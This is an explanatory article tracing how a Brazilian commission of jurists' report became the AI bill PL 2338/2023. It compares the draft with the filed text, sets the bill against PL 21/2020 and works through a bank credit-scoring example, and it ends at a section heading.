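# How the Commission of Jurists' Report Became Brazil's AI Bill, PL 2338/2023

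## What was the commission of jurists asked to write, and what did it deliver?

PL 2338/2023 is a bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, an ordinary bill, which Congress cites by number and year.) Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed it on 3 May 2023, and the full Senate approved an amended version on 10 December 2024. The text he filed grew out of the work of a commission of eighteen jurists, known by its Portuguese acronym CJSUBIA, which he had appointed in February 2022. He had asked the commission to rewrite three bills already before the Senate, which is procedurally different from drafting a new one. In December 2022 it gave him a new draft law inside a report of more than 900 pages.

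### How a bill moves through Congress

Brazil's Congress has two chambers, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate, and an ordinary bill has to pass both. The chamber where a bill starts is the initiating house, and the one that examines it second is the reviewing house. If the reviewing house amends the bill, it returns to the initiating house, which decides on the changes. PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so it went to the Chamber after the Senate approved it in December 2024, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported. An earlier AI bill, PL 21/2020, began in the Chamber, which passed it in September 2021 and sent it to the Senate as the reviewing house.

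A rapporteur (*relator*) studies the bill, recommends how to vote and usually drafts the changes. When the changes are large, the rapporteur can offer a substitute (*substitutivo*), an amendment that replaces the whole text while the bill keeps its number and its place in the procedure. Bills on the same subject can also move together under joint processing (*tramitação conjunta*). Senator Eduardo Gomes, for example, later covered PL 210/2024, PL 266/2024 and other AI bills in a single report. Once a house approves one of the joined bills, the others are superseded (*prejudicados*) and shelved.

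### A substitute for three bills

By early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it: PL 5051/2019, from Senator Styvenson Valentim; PL 21/2020, from Deputy Eduardo Bismarck; and PL 872/2021, from Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, dated their joint processing to 3 February 2022. On 17 February, Pacheco, as president of the Senate, created the commission by Act no. 4/2022 at the suggestion of Gomes, the bills' rapporteur.

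The jurists were asked to support the drafting of a substitute text that would inform the Senate's consideration of the three bills, according to the official summary of the Act in the commission's file (Senado Federal, 2022). Their role was advisory, since they could not file or amend anything themselves. The substitute was meant to replace the text of existing bills, and the mandate did not mention a new bill.

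The commission first met formally on 30 March 2022. According to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), its president described the task as helping to draft the Senate's substitute and so continuing a process the Chamber had begun. Bismarck attended and offered the reports his side had prepared. One member, Clara Iglesias Keller, already objected to article 3 of the current text, which she thought favoured self-regulation too much.

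By December the commission's rapporteur was speaking of an *anteprojeto*, a draft law that might become a separate bill. The Senado Federal's undated outline of the chapters is titled *Estrutura base do Projeto de Lei*, or "basic structure of the bill". These terms are weak evidence of a change of plan, because the commission's president kept calling the text a draft substitute to the end, and nobody at the last two meetings proposed filing it separately.

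### Who the jurists were

The commission's president was Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. Its rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília. Pacheco described the group as specialists in civil and digital law, which is a fair but incomplete description.

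Several members had worked on data protection. Danilo Doneda had helped to write Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD. Miriam Wimmer worked at the national data protection authority, Fabrício da Mota Alves sat with Doneda on the national privacy council, and Bruno Bioni had written on the LGPD's history. Claudia Lima Marques specialised in consumer law, Filipe Medon in civil liability, Mariana Valente in copyright, Keller in regulation, and Juliano Maranhão in the law of AI, on which he had lectured since the 1990s. Victor Marcel Pinheiro and Frederico Quadros D'Almeida were on the Senate's staff. The remaining five (Ana Frazão, Wederson Siqueira, Thiago Sombra, Georges Abboud and Estela Aranha) came from law teaching and legal practice. Maranhão said on the first day that the subject also needed computer scientists, engineers and social scientists, and he expected the public hearings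 to supply them.

The membership had drawn a sharper objection before the commission first met, when more than fifty civil society organisations wrote to the Senate's presidency in February 2022 to complain that the list included no Black or Indigenous jurists. García and Venturini (2024), in *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, the fullest study of who took part in the commission's work, cite reports from the time that the Senate called public hearings partly in response. The commission later wrote in its final report that the hearings had included speakers of many racial and gender identities, but García and Venturini could not check this because the Senate published no figures on either. Speaking at a hearing also gives someone much less influence than voting on the text, and Cueva read out the same eighteen members' names in December as in March.

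Race came up again in the written contributions. In *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), IRIS, a Brazilian internet research institute, asked for principles specifically on anti-racism. The commission partly met this request. The twelve principles in its draft include non-discrimination and "justice, equity and inclusion", but none mentions racism. Mendes told her colleagues that Brazil's structural racism had been a constant concern in the drafting.

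The other complaint, about pace, came from members of the commission. Pacheco had given them 120 days. At the first meeting, Cueva, Frazão and Aranha all called that very short, though Sombra thought the schedule workable. The work was originally due to finish on 12 August 2022, with a pause for the congressional recess. On 14 July, the commission received another 120 days.

### Hearings, a seminar and a hundred letters

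The work plan had three stages, and Mendes devoted the first two largely to gathering outside views. The commission held public hearings on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May 2022, with twelve panels on topics from the definition of AI to civil liability and the choice of a regulator. An international seminar with seven panels followed on 9 and 10 June. Anyone could send a written contribution. The commission also asked the Senate's legislative consultants to study AI regulation in more than thirty countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies whose AI principles had already shaped the Brazilian debate.

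Pacheco put the totals at more than seventy experts and 102 written contributions. García and Venturini, who rebuilt the lists from Senate documents, arrived at 61 speakers in the hearings, 26 in the seminar and 103 contributions. They also sorted them by sector, counting a speaker or a contribution twice where it belonged to two:

| Sector | Public hearings | International seminar | Written contributions |
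|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 | 11 | 13 |
| Private sector | 19 | 5 | 37 |
| Civil society | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| Government | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Individuals | – | – | 30 |

The commission chose the speakers for the hearings. Academics were the largest group, and most of them were from law. Four-fifths of the institutions in the hearings were from São Paulo, Brasília and Rio de Janeiro. Where anyone could take part, the private sector contributed the most. Of its 37 contributions, 32 came from trade associations and chambers, which García and Venturini take as a sign of how much money and staff the sector could devote to the process. They found no contribution from a trade union or other workers' group, with the possible exception of an association of Black women jurists. Most of the people in the "individuals" row had an institutional affiliation.

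Half the seminar's speakers came from the United States and eleven from Europe. One came from Africa, one from the rest of Latin America, and none from Asia. Cueva named them all in his closing speech, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022). They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two officials of the European Commission, at a time when the European Union was negotiating its own AI law. Cueva also lists Jamila Venturini, one of the two scholars who later measured participation, on the May panel about bias and discrimination. Readers can easily check the two scholars' counts against the speech. An advocate from civil society would be likely to share their view that the sector was under-represented.

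On 18 May the commission split into five subgroups, under Doneda, Wimmer, Keller, Bioni and Valente. They divided up the subject like this:

- concepts, foundations and principles
- rights and governance rules
- risk categories and impact assessment
- measures to encourage innovation
- supervision and enforcement

Each subgroup proposed chapters and Mendes assembled them, almost entirely in private. Between the seminar in June and the final vote in December, the commission held one formal meeting, on 20 October, for which the Senate's file records only the approval of earlier minutes. Marques said at the end that the members had spoken little in public and done much in their other meetings.

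As a result, it is far easier to find out who addressed the commission than why it chose one option over another. Mendes did disclose one internal debate, over whether public-sector AI needed its own chapter. The members settled on a single provision with additional duties for the state.

### The report and the draft

The commission approved its report on 1 December 2022, in a 49-minute meeting. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Mendes summarised the draft by video link, Cueva invited discussion but there was none, and the members approved the draft. Mendes stressed that they had been unanimous, which she said none of them had expected. Cueva held back publication until the formal handover because the report still needed small formal adjustments.

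The commission handed over its report on 6 December, and Pacheco received his copy the same day. Doneda had died since the vote, which he had been too ill to attend, and his colleagues spent much of their last meeting on tributes to him. In the transcript of that day, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Sombra called the text a starting point that legislators would have to discuss and change. On 8 December the Senate declared the commission's work complete, sent the report for publication and ordered that it be attached to the three bills, which was still the draft's official destination under the mandate.

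The report fills pages 4 to 915 of a supplement to the Senate's gazette. The draft law, with just over forty articles, takes up very little of that. The commission also included an explanatory statement, the reasons for its technical and political choices, an account of the hearings and the seminar, and a list of the written contributions. Bioni called the report a library on artificial intelligence, and Mota Alves joked that it would keep students amused for a long time.

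The draft would give rights to everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, and impose duties that grow with that risk. People would have the right to know that they were dealing with an AI system, to get an explanation of its output, and to have their data protected. They could also contest decisions that significantly affected them. Suppliers would have to assess each system's risk before putting it on the market. The draft would ban a few uses, such as general scoring of citizens by the state. Systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit or criminal investigation, would count as high-risk and carry extra duties, including an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a documented study of risks and remedies. The executive branch would choose an authority to supervise compliance.

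Maranhão acknowledged that the commission had concentrated on relations between the suppliers and operators of AI and the people who use it or are affected by it, and had left out jobs, the environment and public investment in AI. He left those subjects to later debates and possibly later laws.

### December 2022 to May 2023

Very little is on record about the next five months. The commission's file went to the Senate's archive on 19 December. The legislature ended its last full year in 2022, so the jurists had delivered their text to a Senate some of whose members were about to change. On 10 January 2023, two lawyers, Palhares and Villela (2023), described the report to their firm's readers in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*. They still presented the draft as a substitute for the three bills, and noted that it drew on OECD recommendations,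 as PL 21/2020 had.

On 3 May, Pacheco filed PL 2338/2023. In its justification, he thanked the jurists by name, recounted their hearings and gave the date they had handed over their report. He then turned to the new bill without mentioning any consultation or redrafting in between, or saying when he had decided to file the text as a separate bill.

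## What did Pacheco file in May 2023, and how did it differ from the commission's draft?

Pacheco filed the commission's draft with light copy-editing. In the first 34 articles, which contain the definitions, rights, risk categories, duties, liability rules and most of the authority's powers, the two texts differ only in grammar, punctuation and a few connecting words. Only one of these changes could plausibly affect how the law would work. For the last eleven articles, which include fines, copyright and entry into force, the evidence is descriptions written before the filing. These match the filed bill on most of the main rules but cannot show that the wording is identical.

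### The filing and its justification

Pacheco filed the bill on 3 May 2023 as its only author. Its title, "on the use of artificial intelligence", is narrower than its first article, which also covers development and implementation. In the written justification that follows the bill's 45 articles, Pacheco described the jurists' contribution in two ways. He thanked them for sharing "the final text, which I now present". He later wrote that the initiative "is based on the conclusions" of the commission, a description that would also fit a bill rewritten from scratch.

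Gomes was also inconsistent a year later. In *Parecer*, his report on the Senate's AI bills, Gomes (2024) wrote that the bill had used the jurists' draft "to a large extent", and a few pages later that Pacheco had presented the draft as PL 2338/2023. A comparison of the articles supports the second account.

Much of the justification also comes from the explanatory statement that the jurists addressed to Pacheco on 6 December 2022, printed just before the draft in Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022). Both documents say the law has a "double objective", to protect people affected by AI and to give companies legal certainty, and both deny that there is a trade-off between rights and economic growth. Their summaries of the liability rules are almost identical. The filed version changes "substitute" to "proposition", since the text no longer replaced another bill. But the word "draft" remained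 in the passage saying that rules are graded by risk throughout the text, where the jurists' "draft of the proposed substitute" became "draft of the proposition".

In his justification for the bill, Pacheco left out the jurists' statement that racism is central among Brazil's structural inequalities, and their insistence that their proposal was not, and should not be, a legal transplant of foreign rules. He mentioned the Inter-American Convention against Racism, the source of the bill's definitions of discrimination, but dropped the jurists' remark that the convention has the status of a constitutional amendment in Brazil. He also omitted their reason for restricting live biometric identification in public places, which was that many contributors had warned of its dangers. These cuts have no legal effect, because the justification would not become part of the law and the articles on discrimination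 and biometrics did not change. But they gave senators less explanation of why the jurists had written those articles.

### Articles 1 to 34

Article 1 is word for word the same in both texts. It sets general national rules for AI to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. The eight definitions in article 4 differ only in accents and punctuation. The six basic rights, three outright bans, fourteen high-risk uses, civil liability rules and provision on the supervisory authority have the same content and appear in the same places.

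The table lists the changes. The *caput* of an article is its opening sentence, before any numbered items or paragraphs.

| Provision | Change on filing | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Reference to the three older bills replaced by a title and the enacting formula | Form |
| Arts. 2, 3 and 14, *caput* | Definite articles added before "implementation" and "use" | Wording |
| Art. 2, X | "As well as" becomes "and" | Wording |
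| Art. 3, XI | A preposition added before "unforeseen effects" | Wording |
| Art. 5 | "These rights" becomes "the rights described in the *caput*"; an accent added and a stray article removed | Wording |
| Art. 7 | "Artificial intelligence system" shortened to "system" in the *caput*; an article dropped in § 3 | Wording |
| Art. 8, I and III | "As well as" removed | Wording |
| Art. 11 | Decisions that "can" create risks become decisions that "may" (*podem* to *possam*) | Wording |
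| Art. 13, § 4 | Singular verb corrected to plural | Form |
| Art. 14, I and II | Misprint *deste lei* corrected; a missing article supplied | Form |
| Art. 17, II | Access to teaching "and" training institutions becomes "or" | Wording |
| Art. 17, IV | Spelling of *elegibilidade* corrected | Form |
| Art. 18 | Lettered criteria become numbered; "the list" becomes "the list mentioned in the *caput*" | Form |
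| Art. 18, III | "Material and moral" harm becomes "material or moral" | Possibly substance |
| Art. 20, II and IV | "As well as" becomes "and"; a repeated "measures" dropped | Wording |
| Art. 30, § 1 | A comma replaces the first of two "ands" | Wording |
| Chapter VII, title | *Das comunicação* corrected to *Da comunicação* | Form |
| Arts. 15, 22 and 32 | Commas added | Form |
| Throughout | Accents before *sua*, capital letters, semicolons, and "and" or "or" before the last item of a list | Form |

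The possible change of substance is in article 18, which lists the grounds on which the authority may add uses to the prohibited or high-risk lists. One ground in the draft was a high potential for harm "of a material and moral order, as well as discriminatory". Read strictly, this requires both material and moral harm, so a system that risked only financial loss would not qualify. In the filed bill, either kind of harm is enough.

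The practical effect would be small. The authority needs only one of nine grounds, and another covers any system that could impair people's rights or their use of a service. The draft already had "material or moral" three items further down, in the ground covering harm previously caused by a similar system. An editor was probably making the two items consistent, and nothing in the justification suggests that Pacheco wanted to widen the authority's powers.

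The filed bill repeats mistakes from the draft, which give a better idea of how the editor worked. In both texts, article 32 has two "sole paragraphs", a label Brazilian bills use for an article's only paragraph. The first sets out the authority's thirteen tasks, and the next allows lighter requirements for small companies and startups. Both texts also say twice, in article 24, § 4, and article 25, § 1, that the authority decides how often companies must update their impact assessments.

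Smaller slips survived as well:

- The sole paragraph of article 23 ends in a semicolon.
- Article 24, § 5, has a plural noun with a singular adjective (*autoridades competente*).
- Article 26 has the same kind of error (*implementada tais medidas*).
- Article 30, § 2, opens a list that has only one item, and gives "developers" an option although the definitions speak of "suppliers".

Article 5 lets people contest decisions that produce legal effects, while article 9 requires the effects to be "relevant". Neither the jurists nor Pacheco's editor reconciled the two articles, and the inconsistency could matter in court.

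The matching articles are enough to prove the copying. The slips also show that whoever prepared the bill corrected misspellings and missing words but left the structure alone. Pacheco did not say who prepared it, though he thanked the Senate's legislative consultants for supporting the commission. Either the commission missed a good deal in its last adjustments in December, or the further round of corrections before May was equally quick.

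### Articles 35 to 45

The jurists' cross-references show that the filed bill kept the draft's article numbers towards the end of the text. Their explanatory statement puts the copyright exception in article 42, where it also appears in the filed bill. Two earlier articles of the draft refer to article 43 for the publication of information about AI systems, and article 43 of the filed bill creates a public database of high-risk systems. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Mendes told the commission on 1 December that the section on innovation had two main measures, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) and a rule on data mining. The filed bill also has both in one section.

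A law firm's blog post from before the filing, Inside Privacy's *Brazil's Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law*, describes the same sandboxes, database and copyright exception. For copyright, it lists the extraction, reproduction, storage and transformation of works, the same four acts in the same order as the filed article. The post is less exact elsewhere. For example, it describes live biometric identification as requiring a law *or* a court order, but article 15 of the draft requires both. The post is therefore good evidence that a rule was in the draft, but weaker evidence of the rule's precise terms.

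On copyright, the jurists explained that research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries could mine works for data as long as they did not do so for "expressive purposes". That phrase is missing from the filed article, which instead has four conditions:

- the aim is not simply to reproduce, display or disseminate the work
- the use goes no further than its purpose requires
- it does not unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests
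- it does not compete with the normal exploitation of the work

The first condition seems to serve the same purpose as the jurists' phrase. Others may also mine works for analysis if they meet the same conditions, have lawful access, and do not communicate the work to the public. This matches the jurists' remark that the exception would cover other users "in specific situations".

Two accounts from before the filing disagree about the fines. Inside Privacy gave the maximum as R$50 million or 2% of a company's turnover. Wilson Center's *AI Regulation Still Lagging In Brazil* described two tiers, up to 2% of revenue for less serious cases and up to R$50 million for more serious ones. The filed bill has no tiers and applies both limits to every infraction. The two-tier account is more likely a misreading than a sign that the text changed on filing, because the filed clause states both limits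 in one sentence that is easy to misread.

The filed bill would take effect one year after publication. None of these descriptions gives the effective date in the commission's draft, so the date may have changed.

### A bank's credit score under the filed bill

The filed bill has nine chapters: preliminary provisions, rights, risk categories, governance, civil liability, codes of good practice, the reporting of serious incidents, supervision, and final provisions. Most of them would apply to a bank that scored loan applicants with AI. Pacheco used credit eligibility as an example of how AI already affects people every day.

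A bank that builds a system to score personal loan applicants is both its supplier, because it develops the system for a service under its own name, and its operator, because it uses the system for its own benefit. If the bank bought the system from a software company, that company would be the supplier and the bank only the operator. Some foreign texts use the term "user" instead of "operator", but Mendes explained that Brazilians would take "user" to mean the consumer.

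Before putting the system into service, the bank has to make a preliminary assessment of its risk (article 13). This should be simple, because article 17, item V, lists systems that assess people's capacity for debt or set their credit rating as high-risk. The item covers only natural persons, so a system that scored only companies would fall outside it. Mendes said the list was deliberately exhaustive so that companies could know how their systems would be classified. If the bank got the classification wrong, the authority could reclassify the system, and it could penalise the bank for a fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful assessment.

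High-risk systems require testing, documentation, automatic logs and control of bias in the data. The bank's staff must be able to override the system's result or stop it from running. The bank must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment (articles 22 to 26), using professionals who have technical, scientific and legal knowledge and can work independently. They prepare the study, identify and reduce the risks, and then monitor the system. For a credit score, they would have to record how the system works, how many people it could harm and how badly, and the results of tests for discrimination.

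The bank would send the assessment to the authority and keep it up to date while the system is in use, consulting interested parties at each update. It would have to publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets, and the published conclusions would go into the public database.

Before using the system, the bank has to tell the applicant that it is automated, what it decides, what kinds of personal data it uses and what part humans play. If the bank then refuses her the loan, she can ask for an explanation (article 8), which must cover the logic of the system, how much it contributed to the decision, the data it processed and their source, and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion in her case. The explanation is free and due within fifteen days, which the bank can extend once by another fifteen if the case is complex.

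She can also contest the refusal and have incorrect data about her corrected (article 9), and she can ask for a human to review the decision (article 10). The rights to contest and to human review apply only if the decision has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on her interests, as a loan refusal normally would. The bank can skip human review only if it can prove that review is impossible, and it must then find another effective way to reconsider her case. Article 11 requires a human to make the final decision, but only where the effects are hard to reverse or there is a risk to life or physical safety, so it probably would not cover an ordinary loan refusal.

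If the system harms her, the bank's liability is strict (article 27), so she does not have to prove that the bank was at fault. She still has to prove that she suffered harm and that the system caused it. The bank can avoid paying by proving, for example, that she or a third party was solely responsible. For systems that are not high-risk, the bill presumes fault and lets the company try to disprove it.

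Where a software company had supplied the system, article 27 would make each company liable only for its share of the damage. Article 29 matters more to most borrowers because it keeps consumer relationships under Brazil's Consumer Defence Code. Mendes said the Code's strict and joint liability would continue to apply there. Under joint liability, a borrower could claim the full amount from either company without working out how much of the damage each had caused.

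The authority could also fine the bank for breaking the law, whether or not anyone had claimed damages. Article 36 limits the fine for each infraction to 2% of turnover in Brazil in the previous financial year, excluding taxes, or R$50 million, whichever is lower. A bank with a turnover of R$1 billion could therefore be fined up to R$20 million. For a bank with R$4 billion, 2% would be R$80 million, so the R$50 million ceiling applies, which is 1.25% of turnover. Above a turnover of R$2.5 billion, the maximum fine stays at R$50 million and so shrinks as a share of turnover.

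These sums are for the bank as a standalone company. The article also mentions the turnover of the company's "group or conglomerate" but has no rule for when to use the larger figure. For a small lender inside a large banking group, that choice could decide the size of the fine.

Other penalties could cost the largest banks more than R$50 million. The authority could publicise the infraction, suspend the scoring system temporarily or permanently, and forbid the bank to process particular databases. When choosing a penalty, it would have to consider the bank's good faith, cooperation and earlier infractions, and the degree of damage, among other things. Paying a fine would not release the bank from compensating the applicant, or from separate penalties under consumer and data protection law.

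## Why was the text filed as a new bill instead of a rewrite of PL 21/2020?

Pacheco's justification for PL 2338/2023 gives no reason for filing it as a new bill. Because the new bill started in the Senate, the Senate would have the final decision on any amendments the Chamber made. If senators had instead put the jurists' text into PL 21/2020, the Chamber would have had the final decision on their changes, and it had passed that bill, a much lighter one, by a huge majority in 2021. Pacheco may have wanted the Senate to have the final decision, but that is an inference from the rules.

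### The Chamber's bill

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará, proposed PL 21/2020 as Brazil's first general law on AI. Its rapporteur, Luísa Canziani, rewrote it as a substitute. The Chamber approved her version by 413 votes to 15 on 29 September 2021, using the urgent procedure, which shortens the usual committee stages. Both versions contained only basic principles, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's note *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

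The Chamber sent the bill to Pacheco the next day, but the Senate was slower. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020), the official record of the bill, shows that Senator Rodrigo Cunha asked in November 2021 for the science and technology committee to examine it. Three days later, Congress's pro-business caucus wrote to the Senate urging it to take up and approve the bill. The Senate received the bill in plenary only on 3 February 2022, and joined it to two Senate bills the same day. Two weeks later, Pacheco created the commission.

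Senators never voted on Cunha's request. When Pacheco filed PL 2338/2023 fifteen months later, no Senate committee had yet examined the Chamber's bill.

### What PL 21/2020 provided

The text that deputies approved, the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), has ten articles. Article 5 lists eight principles, most of them broad. It recommends, for example, that companies identify and reduce bias that would break existing law. The principle of transparency comes closest to an individual right. It would let people know that they were dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and who was responsible for it. If the system posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights, they could also learn the general criteria by which it worked, unless this revealed trade secrets. The bill sets no deadline for answering such requests and no penalty for refusing them.

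Article 6 is addressed to the state, which could make specific rules for AI "only when absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law. Before adopting a rule, the government would have to consult the public and study the rule's likely effects. It would also have to weigh a system's risks against its benefits, and against the risks of similar systems that do not use AI. Where it found a high risk, it could ask the company about its safety measures.

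The same article makes fault the general basis of liability, so victims would have to prove that the company had done something wrong. Consumers would not have to prove fault, but each company would pay only for its own part in the harm. Public bodies and private providers of public services would be liable for damage their agents caused, and could recover the money from an agent who was at fault.

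Article 7 has the state mostly promote AI: it would encourage research, train workers, support new teaching methods and make its own AI systems work together. Article 8 leaves supervision to the existing regulator in each sector, which for a bank would presumably be the central bank. These regulators would monitor how companies manage risk, recognise self-regulatory bodies and "establish rights, duties, and responsibilities". The jurists wrote into their draft much of what the Chamber had left for regulators to decide later.

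The table compares the Chamber's text with the filed bill.

| | PL 21/2020 | Filed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable rights | A right to basic information; regulators could create others | Rights to information, explanation, challenge and human review, with a deadline for explanations |
| Risk categories | No lists; government weighs risks case by case | Three banned uses and fourteen high-risk uses, which the authority can extend |
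| Liability | Fault, except for consumers and public services | Strict for high-risk systems; presumed fault for others; consumer law still applies |
| Supervision | Existing sector regulators; no penalties in the bill | One authority chosen by the executive, with power to fine |

Under PL 21/2020, a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system would have to prove the company's fault, and she could demand an explanation of her own case only if a regulator had created that right. The filed bill lists hiring as high-risk, so she could get an explanation and would have to prove only the harm and its cause.

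The two bills differ less for a bank's borrower, because neither would make her prove fault. But the Chamber's bill would limit each company's liability to its own share, so she might have to pursue the bank and its software supplier separately, whereas the Consumer Defence Code lets her claim the whole amount from either. At a hearing in June 2023, Cueva, the commission's president, said the Chamber's approach to liability tried to escape Brazil's legal tradition and the rules already in force, according to the Senado Federal transcript.

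### The argument over light rules

Criticism of PL 21/2020 began well before the commission had a draft. Palhares (2022) wrote in May that part of civil society and some jurists had objected to the bill's approval. FGV (2022), a Brazilian university and research institution, covered the bill's urgent procedure and lack of penalties in a technical note.

Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), writing for a coalition of digital rights groups, made a fuller case against PL 21/2020. They argued that deputies had rushed the bill through without broad participation, and that it gave people no effective way to exercise their rights. They also said it lacked clear duties for companies, a system of oversight and any attempt to eliminate the most dangerous uses.

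The text largely supports them. The only impact study it requires is regulators' study of their own rules, so companies would not have to assess the harm their systems could do. They are also right that victims would generally have to prove fault, though consumers would not.

The charge that the bill suited large technology firms is harder to confirm. Pedro Ramos, a lawyer with technology clients, reported it in an opinion piece, RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, but did not name anyone who had made it. Such firms would certainly welcome some of the bill's provisions, which encourage self-regulation, protect "the freedom of business models" and let developers train AI on copyrighted works if this does not affect the owner's normal exploitation of them. But small developers would also benefit from these provisions, so the text alone cannot show whom deputies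 wanted to help.

Ramos thought the jurists' bill was more likely to strengthen the largest companies, because they can best afford to comply with detailed obligations and survive large fines. This concern is reasonable for any demanding law, and the filed bill partly addresses it by allowing lighter requirements for small companies and startups.

Congresso em Foco reported that Canziani defended her text in the Chamber as a selection of the best international experience. She also argued that the technology was constantly changing, according to The Rio Times. On this view, broad principles will last longer than a list of uses, and regulators who know their sectors can add detail where needed. Ramos made a similar point in favour of the bill's open definitions, although he found the text as a whole too broad. Gomes's 2024 report records that the federal audit court later warned of the risks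 of excessive or premature AI regulation in general.

The case for light rules is strongest where a capable regulator already exists, as in banking, and weaker for products that fall between sectors, such as recruitment software. Because article 6 allows specific rules only when "absolutely necessary", companies could dispute a regulator's attempt to write rules for such products.

### What the new number changed

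When amendments return to the initiating house under article 65 of Brazil's Constitution, it can accept or reject them but cannot write new ones.

If the Senate had rewritten PL 21/2020, the bill would have gone back to the Chamber. Deputies could have accepted the jurists' text, or rejected it and kept the ten articles they had passed in 2021. Either version would then have gone to the president for signature, without returning to the Senate. Because deputies had passed their own text by 413 to 15, a rewrite would have been a considerable risk for senators who wanted the stronger law.

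With PL 2338/2023 the positions are reversed. The Chamber can amend the Senate text, but the amendments return to the Senate, which can restore its own wording. The Chamber can also end the bill by rejecting it. The ten articles of 2021 do not become law by default in either case.

The Senate gave up some speed and some control over the drafting in return. As a rewrite of PL 21/2020, the jurists' text could have reached the president after one vote in each house. As a new bill, it needs a full review in the Chamber, where deputies can write their own amendments, and it may then need another vote in the Senate.

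The Senate sent Pacheco's bill to the Chamber for this review on 17 March 2025. That May, Congresso em Foco (2025) reported that Canziani, who had steered PL 21/2020 through the Chamber, would chair the special committee on the bill that replaced it, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. She told the outlet that the Chamber wanted a more technical and pluralistic debate.

### How a newer bill came to lead

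Filing a new bill did not give the text precedence over PL 21/2020. When the Senate considers several bills together, article 260 of its Internal Rules gives a Chamber bill precedence over a Senate bill, and an older bill precedence over a newer one. PL 21/2020 was a Chamber bill and was older than PL 2338/2023.

The heading of Gomes's June 2024 report lists the bills in this order, with PL 21/2020 first, then the Senate bills from oldest to newest, which puts PL 2338/2023 fifth. But Gomes recommended approving PL 2338/2023 and declaring the others superseded. He explained that it was the most comprehensive because it combined general principles with specific rules, while PL 21/2020 and four of the Senate bills dealt essentially with principles. He did not mention precedence when explaining the choice.

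Precedence determined the order in which the bills appeared, but the Senate still built its law on a newer one, PL 2338/2023. Gomes used that bill as a base because its text was longer and more detailed. This doesn't explain why the final law had to carry the newer bill's number, since he could have offered the same consolidated text as a substitute to PL 21/2020.

### Who made the choice, and did anyone explain it?

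The Senate could still have rewritten PL 21/2020 when Pacheco filed his bill. In February 2023, at the start of the new legislature, it confirmed that PL 21/2020 and the two bills joined to it were still pending. Companies also treated these bills as the place to discuss the jurists' work. ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies, sent comments on the commission's report in February and March, and the Senate filed them under PL 21/2020. In a joint letter with another organisation, ABES asked the Senate not to vote on the report before a broad public consultation.

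Pacheco's justification doesn't say why he filed a new bill, and neither the jurists nor Gomes explained it. At the June 2023 hearing, held by a council that advises Congress on the media, Cueva said only that a text meant as a substitute for the Chamber's bills had become a Senate bill with Pacheco as its author. He added that the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 had ended earlier doubts about regulating AI at all. That may help explain why Pacheco acted when he did, but a substitute would have met the same demand. The council's president, Miguel Matos, recalled that Pacheco had filed the bill on the day the council's members took office, and had named AI regulation in his speech as a subject for them to discuss. Gomes's history of the bill goes from the jurists' report to the new bill number without explaining the change.

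Several motives are possible, but no document supports any of them. The most plausible is control over the final text, because starting the bill in the Senate gave that house the final say, which would have been obvious to a Senate president. The new bill also made Pacheco the sole author, whereas a substitute would have kept Bismarck's name on it. Ramos, writing in RedeGN, suggested competition between legislators or growing hostility to large technology companies. Such hostility could explain a stricter text but not a new bill, since a substitute could have been just as strict.

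Ramos also complained that the commission had preferred a new bill "from scratch" over the Chamber's text and had not justified this in its final report. He was right that nobody had explained the new bill, but Pacheco, not the commission, had decided to file one. The jurists had written the substitute they were asked for.

Saying that the jurists started from scratch is also an exaggeration. Their draft is far longer than PL 21/2020 and works differently, but both include regulatory sandboxes, codes of good practice and a copyright exception for training or data analysis. Azevedo and colleagues, who much preferred the new bill, described it as part of a continuing debate and advised against treating it as a rival to the earlier proposals. That is a fair description of the ideas, but the two bills did compete procedurally, because the Senate could not approve one as the general law on AI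 without shelving the other.

### The end of PL 21/2020

On 16 August 2023 the Senate joined PL 21/2020 to PL 2338/2023 and four other bills, and sent them all to the new AI committee. Senator Jorge Kajuru had requested the joint processing in July. The same order disposed of Cunha's 2021 request, which had gone almost two years without a vote.

On 5 December 2024, the committee recommended that the Senate declare PL 21/2020 superseded. Five days later, the full Senate approved a substitute text for PL 2338/2023, and PL 21/2020 was archived with six other bills. The Senate had never voted on the Chamber's text.

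## How did the bill pass to the Senate's AI committee, and what did Eduardo Gomes do with it?

The Senate took no action on Pacheco's bill for more than two months, then sent it to a temporary committee that Pacheco had proposed. As the committee's rapporteur, Gomes kept the bill's combination of individual rights and duties graded by risk. He dropped the jurists' special liability rules, removed credit scoring from the high-risk list, strengthened the sector regulators, and added rules on copyright and generative AI. The committee approved his text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed it almost unchanged five days later.

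### A committee for one subject

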